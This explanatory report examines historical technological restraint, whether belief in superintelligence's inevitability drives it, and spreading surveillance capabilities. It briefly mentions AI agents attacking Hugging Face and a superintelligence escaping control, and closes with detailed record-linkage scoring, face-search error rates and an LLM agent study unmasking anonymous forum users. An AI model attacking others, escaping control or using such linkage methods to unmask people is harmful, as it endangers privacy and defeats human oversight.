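The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to. President Nixon's advisers had concluded that these weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons, but were cheap and might help poorer enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans their development, production and stockpiling. It now has 189 parties.

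The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it. Its secret programme, Biopreparat, employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and worked on anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus, according to *Restricting dangerous research*, a review of past controls on science. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the deception lasted until President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

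The convention has no inspectors, so cheating carried little risk, and Soviet leaders could tell themselves that the Americans were probably cheating too. The United States still held back, mainly because it could deter an attack with nuclear weapons and did not need to match a Soviet germ programme. By contrast, a government that expected a rival's superintelligence to overpower its nuclear deterrent would have no such fallback.

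Because of the treaty, no country today admits to having or wanting biological weapons, which makes it harder to recruit scientists, train troops or threaten anyone. But this is a norm against being *seen* to have the weapons, so it stops a secret programme only if somebody can find it.

### A pause that ended

In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new method for joining genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying foreign genes might spread disease or cancer. Researchers had strong reasons to continue, since the method promised major discoveries, and it later made an industry possible. But most of them paused these experiments until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to match safety precautions to the danger of each experiment.

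Some experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes and DNA that contained toxin genes. The US government turned the rules into formal guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1978 scientists had used bacteria to make human insulin. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions when they aren't sure they can contain a new threat.

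The general pause on the riskiest recombinant DNA work lasted about seven months. Soviet scientists continued their recombinant DNA research during it, just as Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, was getting started. The biologists who paused therefore lost time to that programme, although nobody knows whether those months made any difference.

Asilomar is often described as a success for restraint, which is fair if the aim was to buy time. SRM360's *SRM bans and moratoria* distinguishes permanent bans from moratoria, which last until people meet certain conditions, and Asilomar was a moratorium. More recent pauses in biology were also moratoria. In January 2012, flu researchers stopped experiments on how bird flu might spread between mammals. They planned to wait sixty days but waited a year. The US government paused funding for similar work from 2014 to 2017.

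The closest attempt in AI was a March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI more powerful than the best model of the day. No leading company agreed to it. *In 1974 genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2023) compares it with the biologists' letter. The biologists belonged to a small academic field that depended on public grants and had nothing to sell yet, so a few respected people could ask for a pause and mostly get one. By 2023, AI already had products, investors and competing companies.

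### Mirror bacteria and codebreaking

Two current cases are still undecided. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in the journal Science called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things mostly use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise molecules largely by their shape, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

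The incentive to make mirror bacteria is modest. Mirror-image molecules break down slowly in the body and could make good drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. Some of the scientists behind the warning had been working towards mirror cells themselves. The scientists relied on persuading colleagues and funders, much as the biologists did in 1974, but they acted at an earlier stage, when they thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. The fact that nobody has made one in the two years since is therefore not yet evidence that the norm works.

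Codebreaking is a more revealing case for AI because it involves AI companies. On 3 December 2026 the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography. According to the summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

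VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had alarmed the government by warning that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Some officials feared that China might steal the work. According to VandeHei, the administration asked for a pause, but it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

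The companies responded publicly on 5 December in a joint statement. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that these posed no immediate threat. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and promised to move their own systems to safer encryption by the first half of 2027, but they did not announce a pause. They also endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that on 8 December the NSA pushed back on the reports and said it was not slowing AI.

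So the public evidence shows restraint in publishing but not in research. That restraint is new. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, though the attacks did not affect systems in use. If the reported request is accurate, the NSA wanted to control who had the capability rather than have everyone give it up, which is much closer to wartime nuclear secrecy than to Asilomar.

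### When several people invent the same thing

Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, and such coincidences are common. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. They argued that once a culture has the necessary knowledge and a reason to look, somebody will find the answer, and it hardly matters who. If that is right, a scientist who refuses to build something only changes who invents it.

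In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, worked out public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept the work classified. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in the United States in 1976 without knowing of the British work, and a practical method followed within two years. British secrecy delayed public use by a few years at most.

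The US government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. It had classified cryptography as a munition since 1954, so companies could need an arms export licence to sell encryption software overseas. Activists printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts, and a programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program on the internet. American companies complained that they had to sell weaker products abroad. A court ruled in 1996 that source code was protected speech, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the controls. It had failed to restrain a technology that was cheap to copy, easy to hide and valuable to business.

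Independent invention is strong evidence that one inventor's refusal achieves little, but weaker evidence about what happens when funders, governments and colleagues discourage everyone at once. Ogburn and Thomas could only count things that people had invented, which excludes technologies that nobody developed, such as human cloning, so their list has the opposite problem from Maas's.

Nuclear weapons are the most serious case of restraint failing. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret, but a rival group in Paris published anyway. The United States built the bomb largely out of fear that Germany would build one first, although Germany had by then given up on having one before the war ended. In 1946 the Americans offered to surrender their weapons to international control, but only after enforcement was in place. The Soviet Union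 wanted the weapons dismantled first, and tested its own bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes from this period that a disruptive technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible, though most of them still fail.

Restraint worked much better at limiting how many countries got nuclear weapons. *Paths Untaken* counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states pursued or considered, most of which they abandoned. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. American security guarantees, inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty all helped.

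Which half of this history is relevant depends on what would make superintelligence dangerous. If the danger grows with the number of countries that have it, keeping that number at nine would be a great achievement. But a policy that stopped every country except the first would have failed if the first superintelligence could escape control or give its owner lasting dominance.

### How AI compares

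The table gives a rough comparison of AI with these cases, on features that make restraint easier or harder.

| Technology | Profit | Visibility to outsiders | Cost of entry | Military value | Was harm seen first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small | Low until a birth | Moderate | None | Yes, in animals |
| Heritable editing | Small so far | Low until a birth | Low | Little | Yes, in laboratory embryos |
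| Biological weapons | None | Low | Low for a state | Some, but less for nuclear powers | Yes, from natural epidemics |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Uncertain then, large later | Low | Low | Some | No |
| Mirror bacteria | Uncertain | Low | High for now | Doubtful, as they could infect the user | No |
| Nuclear weapons | None | Fairly high | Very high | Very high | Not before the first bomb |
| Frontier AI | Very large already | High for data centres, low for what they run | Very high, but falling | High | In part |

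The most obvious difference between AI and the technologies that were abandoned is profit. According to Maas, countries and companies found it easier to drop a technology that needed many years of work, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing during development. A nuclear aircraft is useless until it is finished, while each generation of AI earns money that helps pay for the next. Maas adds that restraint was easier where a single institution controlled the technology or the public disliked it, and considers these conditions weaker or absent for AI.

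The history of nuclear power suggests one way to slow AI down. Tougher regulation and public opposition led countries to build fewer plants, so engineers learned less about building them cheaply, and the technology stayed expensive. Limits on selling AI might similarly reduce the money and experience that go into better models. AI Impacts is unsure how well this would work, because a company might be able to develop dangerous systems while deploying very little.

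The high cost of developing frontier AI is the factor that most favours restraint. He Jiankui edited human embryos with a small team and laboratory equipment that many universities have, whereas a frontier AI developer needs billions of dollars' worth of chips. But those chips also have many harmless uses, so having them looks less suspicious than having a uranium enrichment plant. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that these other uses may make AI harder to monitor than earlier technologies, and that a global halt to dangerous AI has no perfect precedent.

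Visible harm has helped bring about restraint. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Chernobyl and Fukushima, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face shortly before OpenAI's first pause. Asilomar shows that people will sometimes stop before anything has gone wrong, but that pause was brief and required little sacrifice. AI may continue to produce accidents that frighten people but allow recovery, though nobody can count on that, and the public may draw the wrong lesson from them.

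Timing also makes restraint on AI harder. Scientists have the most influence when a field is young, and even then a norm of restraint can depend on very few people. Climate researchers largely avoided geoengineering until 2006, when the editor of a major journal broke the taboo, and the number of papers then rose more than twentyfold. AI is long past its early stage. Many thousands of people have built careers on it, and the leading AI companies are among the most valuable in the world.

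Restraint on AI might also require much stricter compliance than restraint on earlier technologies. Two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a policy that prevents half of them from being built does about half the good. He Jiankui's defection affected three children, but a single defector who built superintelligence could be enough to undo everyone else's restraint. Suppose ten groups could build it, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so each year. The chance that all ten hold back for twenty years is 0.98 to the power of 200, or about 2 per cent. With only two such groups, it would be about 45 per cent. Restraint is therefore much more plausible while few organisations can afford to build superintelligence.

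### What the record can prove

A single clear case of restraint refutes the claim that people always build whatever they can. Human cloning is probably one such case, even allowing for its technical difficulty, and so is the United States' renunciation of biological weapons. These cases also refute the argument that restraint must fail once somebody calls a technology inevitable.

These cases cannot show how often restraint works, because that would require a list of all the technologies people were tempted to build, including the ones they built, and neither Maas nor AI Impacts has one. Thirty years without a human clone also doesn't show that there will never be one, so the record provides little evidence about whether superintelligence will eventually arrive.

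Maas's *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, another version of the same essay, concludes that the history should make people "slightly more optimistic" about restraint, but does not show that restraint on AGI would be easy or wise. "Slightly" seems right, because the successes mostly involved weak incentives to build. The nearest precedent for a technology with great military value and a very high cost of entry is the atomic bomb, which the United States built within a few years of deciding to and the Soviet Union built four years later.

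## Does believing that superintelligence is inevitable make it more likely?

Believing that superintelligence is inevitable probably makes it more likely, but nobody has measured by how much, and the effect depends on what people believe. Someone who thinks superintelligence is possible and close has reason to invest in it, but also to campaign against it. Someone who thinks nobody can stop it has much less reason to campaign. American senators have heard the claim that nobody can stop it and have sometimes repeated it, but there is very little evidence about whether it changed what they did.

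### How a belief can make itself true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton explained the self-fulfilling prophecy with the example of a bank run. A rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, its customers rush to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals cause it to fail. The political theorist Langdon Winner made a similar argument about technology in *Prophets of Inevitability* (MIT Technology Review, 1998). Winner wrote that if everyone thinks technological trends are inescapable, "they probably will become so". His main worry was that people who should help decide how schools, clinics and workplaces use technology would see no point in fighting the inevitable.

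This argument does not depend on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen doubted that technology drives history, but thought that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences." Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) applies their remark to AI.

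Believing that superintelligence is inevitable could make it more likely in three ways. The belief could attract money and talented researchers, convince companies and governments that they have to be first, and lead lawmakers to stop considering whether to prevent superintelligence. O'Sullivan describes all three and calls the process "the manufacture of inevitability".

But they require different beliefs. An investor only has to think the technology will work and make money. A company that races has to think a rival would otherwise get there first, and that this matters. Only the lawmakers' resignation depends on believing that superintelligence can't be prevented.

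Resignation does the most damage when it is mistaken and restraint would have greatly lowered the chance of superintelligence. The analyst from earlier puts the chance of superintelligence by 2050 at 90 per cent without restraint and 20 per cent with it. If a sense of inevitability cuts the chance of restraint from 40 to 10 per cent, the analyst's overall probability rises from 62 to 83 per cent. The colleague thinks restraint would only lower the chance from 84 to 74 per cent, so the same fall in the chance of restraint raises the colleague's overall probability only from 80 to 83 per cent. A bank run likewise does more harm to a sound bank than to one that was about to fail anyway.

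### Money and talent

There is some direct testimony that belief in AGI attracted the first money and researchers. Sam Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has spent years warning about superintelligence, so Altman may have enjoyed teasing him, but the claim is plausible. Both companies set out to build AGI years before they had much to sell, so their early backers needed some belief in it.

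O'Sullivan thinks the same belief explains the far larger sums that came later, including Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. If a company is building humanity's last invention, ordinary business measures may seem irrelevant. Universities then open research centres on the subject, young researchers go where the funding is, and other approaches to AI are left short of money and researchers.

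This is harder to establish, because O'Sullivan offers no data that would separate belief in superintelligence from an ordinary expectation of profit. Microsoft has put OpenAI's models into many of its products. The leading AI companies now take in billions of dollars a quarter, so even an investor who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has a reason to fund them.

Belief in a technology has also failed to produce it. Since the mid-twentieth century, as O'Sullivan points out, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades, and in the 1970s governments cut funding when the results disappointed them. The confident predictions of human cloning that Karpf recalls did not bring it about either. Belief can probably speed up a technology that already works, but it can't make a technology work.

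### Transformationalists, sceptics and the pressure to be first

Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini divide the debate about AI's future into two camps. "Transformationalists" think continued AI development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics" doubt it. Each camp has a strong and a weak version, depending on how much certainty its members claim or demand.

| Camp | Strong version | Weak version |
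|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | The transformation is certain (Vinge, Kurzweil) | It is likely but not guaranteed (Bostrom) |
| Skeptics | Nobody can usefully predict technology so far ahead (the philosopher Margaret Boden) | Prediction is possible, but growth will level off (the forecaster Theodore Modis) |

The camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether technological growth will keep accelerating. Fisher and Severini point out that a strong transformationalist has to be certain about all three. Someone who was 90 per cent confident of each, and treated them as independent, would be only 73 per cent confident of all three together. But the third requirement seems too strict for superintelligence, because progress could slow down and still produce it. The sceptics' forecasts are no more reliable. Modis predicted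 in 2005 that internet use would level off at about 72 per cent of people, and in the United States it is now about 92 per cent.

Fisher and Severini also think the transformationalist belief reinforces itself. Those who hold it feel immense pressure to be first, and if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be "because enough powerful competitors" came to believe that it was. Surveys may help spread the belief. Bostrom based his expectations in *Superintelligence* on polls of experts, but about 68 per cent of the respondents to one poll came from conferences the pollsters had organised. People who already took AGI seriously were more likely to answer, and their answers helped persuade others.

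Fisher and Severini argue that this pressure to be first exists, but they don't test it. The atomic bomb is probably the best historical example, since the Americans built it in response to a mistaken fear of a German bomb. The two-country game suggests that expecting restraint can also be self-fulfilling if the shared danger is large enough.

### Six Senate hearings

The most detailed evidence about lawmakers comes from Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which studies six hearings on AI oversight held by a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses testified for 15 hours in total, and Leach grouped passages from their testimony by theme. Three ideas kept coming up: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies have to lead its development to protect American values.

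William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" because anyone can read the algorithms and send the software anywhere in the world. Senator Cory Booker said "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". Altman contrasted building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once with giving people and institutions time to come to grips with AI. Leach concedes that Altman never called AI inevitable, but points out that his two options did not include leaving the system unbuilt.

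Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, went further. He acknowledged that some experts wanted to pause AI development, but said "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush with few law enforcers. He also thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Leach concludes that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out legislation that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it.

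These passages show that the idea was in circulation, but they support a weaker conclusion than that. Dally and Booker were mostly talking about AI that already existed. Published algorithms are indeed very hard to recall, but this says little about whether anyone could prevent a system that nobody has built. Blumenthal was making a political forecast, and he was right that no leading company would pause that year. (A senator who predicts that nothing will stop an industry is partly predicting what he and his colleagues will do.)

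Blumenthal did not give up on regulation either. Less than two months after that hearing, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that developers of advanced AI be required to get a licence from an independent body. At the first hearing, Altman had himself suggested licensing the most capable models. The belief that a pause was unrealistic may have ruled out one option, but some fairly strict ones remained.

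It is also unclear who influenced whom. Leach presents the senators as taking up ideas from industry, but Booker talked about the genie at the first hearing, before Dally did at the third. Leach classes eight witnesses simply as tech industry, and five more had a past or partial connection to it. Two of those five, the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, were well-known critics of the companies. Bengio and another witness, Stuart Russell, had signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, and both testified at the hearing where Blumenthal dismissed the idea.

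The method also has limits. One person did all the coding, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have found the same themes. Leach quotes representative passages but doesn't count how often each theme came up, or how often somebody said the opposite. Without a record of the senators' earlier views, or a comparison with senators who did not attend, the study can't show that hearing about inevitability changed anyone's mind.

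Leach also accuses the industry of contradicting itself by calling AI unstoppable while warning that regulation would halt innovation. These claims are compatible if they are about different things. American companies could lose their lead because of regulation even if someone would eventually build the technology anyway. But a witness who makes both claims should say which kind of inevitability they mean, because the second claim implies that laws can affect who builds AI and how quickly.

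Outside AI, *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers* (Leonardi and Jackson, 2004) documents leaders of high-tech companies invoking the inevitability of technology to justify mergers in public. Executives choose whether to merge, so people do use this language about decisions that could have gone the other way.

### Three stories about the future

Companies are not the only ones to talk as if the future were settled. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three influential texts:

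- MIRI's *The Problem*, which warns that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity.
- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, which wants technology to advance as fast as possible.
- The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which is mainly concerned with the harm AI does to marginalised communities.

For each text, they ask what future it describes, whose interests and values it favours, what part science plays, and how much people can still change. They conclude that all three texts treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy each proposes, and that this narrows the range of policies governments consider.

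Warning about what will happen unless people act is nearly the opposite of saying that action is useless. Oldenburg and Papyshev call MIRI's outlook fatalistic, but MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" so that they can halt development. It would have no reason to want one if it thought superintelligence couldn't be prevented. DAIR also thinks people can refuse to build harmful systems. The charge of fatalism better fits Andreessen's manifesto, which presents free markets and more technology as the only way to prosperity and regulation as an obstacle.

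The paper finds similar assumptions in government policy, citing earlier research by Bareis and Katzenbach in which policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach describe a "lock-in" effect, in which governments need to see returns on their investments and keep the promises they have made. This could plausibly sustain a belief after the evidence for it is gone. But Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or something else, and suggest interviewing the people involved.

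### What experiments have tested

No published experiment appears to have tested whether believing that AI is inevitable lowers support for regulating it. The obvious way to test this would be to tell one group that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, tell another that governments could still prevent it, and compare the policies they support. Existing studies have tested related beliefs.

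In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the forecast date of AI job losses affects people's views. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth got no timeline. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, or more supportive of limits on automation, retraining or a universal basic income. Taken together, the three forecasts did raise concern about unemployment, but they did not change the policies people wanted. Only the group that read about 2060 became significantly more worried about job loss. The researchers suggest in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) that this date may have seemed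 more credible.

This experiment varied when AI would arrive rather than whether anyone could stop it, and it was about jobs rather than superintelligence. It is some evidence that a short text about AI's future doesn't easily change the policies people support, but much weaker evidence about how hearing the same message from executives and colleagues for two years would affect a senator.

Another experiment did find something like resignation. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) had about 1,200 people in Britain and about 1,200 in the United States read either that AI replaces jobs or that it creates them. Those who read that it replaces jobs were less willing to engage politically with AI's future development. They may have felt powerless or been angry with politicians, and the results don't show which.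 In a statement from LMU Munich, Granulo suggests telling people that AI's future "is not predetermined". Testing that message would be close to the missing experiment, but the team has not reported doing so.

Messages about other aspects of AI can affect support for regulation, so a message about inevitability might too. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. The survey study *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examines whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing or banning AI, but not whether a sense of inevitability does.

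Psychologists have found one reason why people might be more accepting of something they see as inevitable. *Inaugurating Rationalization* reports three field studies of political changes that people had to live with: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and the presidency of Donald Trump. People played up the good side of each change more in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before. They might come to accept superintelligence in the same way if they were sure it was coming. But this tendency increased once the changes were in place, so expecting superintelligence would probably have a weaker effect than living with it.

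### A convenient belief can still be true

O'Sullivan says the fundamental question about AGI is "who benefits from making us believe" that it is coming, and he answers that the companies building it do. He argues that the belief supports their valuations, makes regulation look petty or dangerous, and gives their executives authority over a future that everyone will share. In ThePrint's *AI dominance is not inevitable. The argument is both misleading and exaggerated*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits argues more simply that AI companies make money when people adopt AI, so they want it to seem inevitable.

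This is a good reason to discount what executives say, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A drug company profits when people believe its vaccine works, but the vaccine may well work. It makes sense to look at evidence from people with less to gain. The superforecasters on the 2026 panel, most of whom don't sell AI, thought AGI was as likely this century as the experts did. People on every side of this debate also accuse the others of self-interest. Fisher and Severini quote Andreessen's complaint that some executives warn about AI because regulation would protect their companies from new competitors.

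O'Sullivan's account also doesn't fit the many people who expect superintelligence and are trying to stop it. Examples include MIRI and Paul Christiano, who wants AI companies to pause. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, released a statement by scientists, faith leaders and others calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the institute's own poll, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, though the group has an interest in that result. Still, someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has little reason to ban it, so a belief that it is near can make it less likely. The same belief can also make it more likely, if Altman is right about Yudkowsky's influence.

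Denying a real trend also does harm. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member and one of the 21 witnesses in Leach's study, told Congress in 2024 that people in policy circles often treated AGI as a pipe dream or "a marketing ploy", while engineers at the big companies pursued it as a serious goal. If Toner was right, at least part of the problem in Washington was too little belief in AGI. Leach, following the linguist Emily Bender, writes that AI will never live up to its hype, but this year's results in mathematics already make that claim look doubtful. The past few months would have badly surprised a government that had planned on that basis.

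People can take a trend seriously without treating it as inevitable. Eisikovits gives the example of smartphones, which seemed an unavoidable part of teenage life until evidence of harm to mental health built up and American school districts began to ban them. The districts could do this without having to deny that smartphones would last. But they could wait for the evidence because the harm was gradual and they could change the rules afterwards. People might not have that chance if a superintelligence escaped control.

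## Which AI capabilities are spreading whether or not superintelligence arrives?

Software that recognises faces, understands speech and links personal records is spreading, and would continue to spread even if every company stopped training new models. *Deep learning, deep knowledge, and super-intelligence* called this inevitable in 2015. The essay was mostly right about what computers would be able to do, but less accurate about how completely anyone could use these capabilities, because recordings and records still belong to many owners and laws limit who can combine them.

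### Checking the 2015 predictions

Before any records were linked, the writer expected computers to find you in every video and photograph ever taken, recognise your voice in every phone call, and understand what you said.

*The past decade and future of AI's Impact on Society* (Bryson, 2019) lists photographs, video and audio among the things people were already searching with AI. Bryson, a computer scientist, dismisses AGI as a myth but still thinks that more accessible knowledge threatens people's identity and autonomy, so people can worry about this without believing in superintelligence. US immigration agents now carry a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

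Software can search video in much the same way, since a video is a series of photographs. But nobody can search every video, because the cameras belong to millions of shops, schools, households and local governments, and many record over old footage within weeks. Investigators therefore have to get access to cameras a few at a time. beSpacific's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* cites a Guardian report that local police had helped immigration agents by tapping into school cameras.

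The prediction about phone calls has come true mainly for calls to businesses. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb, the rental platform, uses an AI model to summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. A computer could easily transcribe every private call too if somebody recorded it, but phone companies mostly don't record what their customers say, and American police generally need a court order to listen in.

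Record-linking has gone furthest in immigration enforcement, where US agencies have used addresses from health insurance and tax files to find people. This is a much narrower version of what the writer feared. Nobody is publicly known to have combined a whole population's financial, school, work and medical records with recordings of their faces and voices. The writer also expected the combined records to give an extremely accurate picture, but their accuracy depends on matching each record to the right person.

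### How software links records

Data linkage means joining records about the same person or thing from separate sources. This is trivial if the records share a tax or insurance number. If they don't, software has to work out which records belong together.

The software first converts everything into a form it can compare. For names and dates, this means making the spelling and format consistent. For a face, a voice or a piece of writing, a neural network produces a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. Engineers train the network to produce similar lists for two photographs of the same person and different lists for photographs of different people. To compare two faces, the software treats each list as a direction in space and measures the angle between the two directions. A small angle suggests that both photographs show the same person.

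Next, the software selects which pairs of records to compare. Two files of 330 million people each, roughly the population of the United States, contain about 100 million billion possible pairs, so software usually compares only records that already match on something, such as year of birth. This shortcut is called blocking.

Then it scores each pair. The standard method predates modern AI. In 1959 Howard Newcombe proposed giving more weight to agreement on rarer values, and in 1969 Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned the idea into a formal theory, according to LIMSWiki's *Record linkage*. Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian Census Longitudinal Dataset, Methodology and Quality Assessment, 2006-2011* (2013) explains how the bureau used it to link people's answers in two censuses. Each field, such as birth date, has two probabilities:

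- m is the chance that the field agrees if both records belong to the same person.
- u is the chance that it agrees if they belong to different people.

If the field agrees, the pair gains log2(m/u) points. If it disagrees, the pair gets log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. The points are bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person. The software adds up the bits from all the fields. Some illustrative values for the United States:

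| Field | m | u | Bits if it agrees | Bits if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 0.97 | 1 in 29,000 | +14.8 | −5.1 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 1 in 2 | +1.0 | −5.6 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 1 in 33,000 | +14.7 | −2.3 |

Agreement on birth date is strong evidence of a match because two strangers rarely share one. Agreement on sex is weak evidence, since half of all pairs of strangers are the same sex, but disagreement is strong evidence against a match because people's recorded sex rarely changes. A different postcode is weaker evidence against a match because people move house.

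Two records that agree on all three fields score 30.5 bits. Before any comparison, each of the 330 million records has a one in 330 million chance of belonging to the right person, which subtracts 28.3 bits from the score. The remaining 2.2 bits give odds of about 4.6 to 1, or about an 82 per cent chance of a true match.

Nearly one such match in five would therefore be wrong. Comparing surnames as well would prevent most of these errors. If a surname has an m of 0.95 and one stranger in a thousand shares it, agreement adds 9.9 bits and raises the chance of a true match above 99.9 per cent. Software can therefore pick one person out of a country using a few ordinary facts, none of them secret.

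Adding up the bits assumes that the fields are independent, but twins often share a birth date, a surname and a postcode. The true values of m and u are also unknown, because finding them requires knowing which records really match. The Australian statisticians used software to estimate them by repeated guessing, and gave partial credit when two recorded ages were within two years of each other. Under Fellegi and Sunter's rule, a human reviews the doubtful pairs that score between two cut-offs.

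How much the errors matter depends on the purpose. A statistics office counting how many nurses changed jobs can tolerate some wrong links if they don't distort the totals much, but an agency looking for one person's address can't average out its mistakes.

Finally, the software joins the matched records into one. The new record has more fields than either original, so it is easier to link to further sources. A few harmless files could grow this way into something like the 2015 writer's "deep knowledge". Errors can also grow, because a record that wrongly combines two people may then match more records from both.

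### Why a face search finds so many strangers

A face recognition system that confuses two different people only once in a million comparisons works very well for unlocking a phone, because the phone compares one face with one other. But searching a database of 50 million people for a match to a photograph takes 50 million comparisons, so it should return about 50 wrong people. The list will probably also include the person in the photograph if they are in the database, but otherwise every match will be wrong.

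An operator can set a stricter cut-off. At one false match in a billion comparisons, the same search would return a wrong person only about one time in twenty, but the system would also miss more of the people it should find, particularly in blurred or badly lit pictures. The operator could instead look only at the closest match, but that may still be a stranger, especially if the right person isn't in the database.

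Knowing a person's sex and year of birth can make a face match more reliable. A match with a false match rate of one in a million provides about 19.9 bits of information, while picking out one person from 50 million takes 25.6. Sex adds 1 bit and year of birth adds about 6.3, which brings the odds to roughly 3 to 1 in favour of a true match. But this information has to come from a source other than the match itself. An agent who looks at the matched record and notes that it fits a woman of about thirty learns very little, since many of the wrong matches would fit too.

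At one false match per million, a search of all 1.2 billion images in the government databases would return about 1,200 false matches. The real system may be more accurate or search only some of the images. The Biggish describes a case in which an immigration agent testified that he "didn't know" which of the app's matches for a woman was correct. Agents detained her anyway, partly because of the "possible match" and partly because she spoke Spanish and was with people they suspected of being noncitizens. Even a small error rate could affect many people, since agents have used the app more than 100,000 times, according to a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago cited in the same account.

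### Finding the owner of an anonymous account

Anonymous accounts online used to be fairly safe because unmasking one could take a skilled investigator hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models could unmask them.

The team needed to know who owned each account to check the models' answers, but it did not want to expose anonymous users. So it chose 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and used a language model to remove their names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then received a summary of what each user had revealed in their posts and searched the web for the person. It named the right person for 226 users (67 per cent) and the wrong one for 25, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. When it did name someone, it was right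 90 per cent of the time. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

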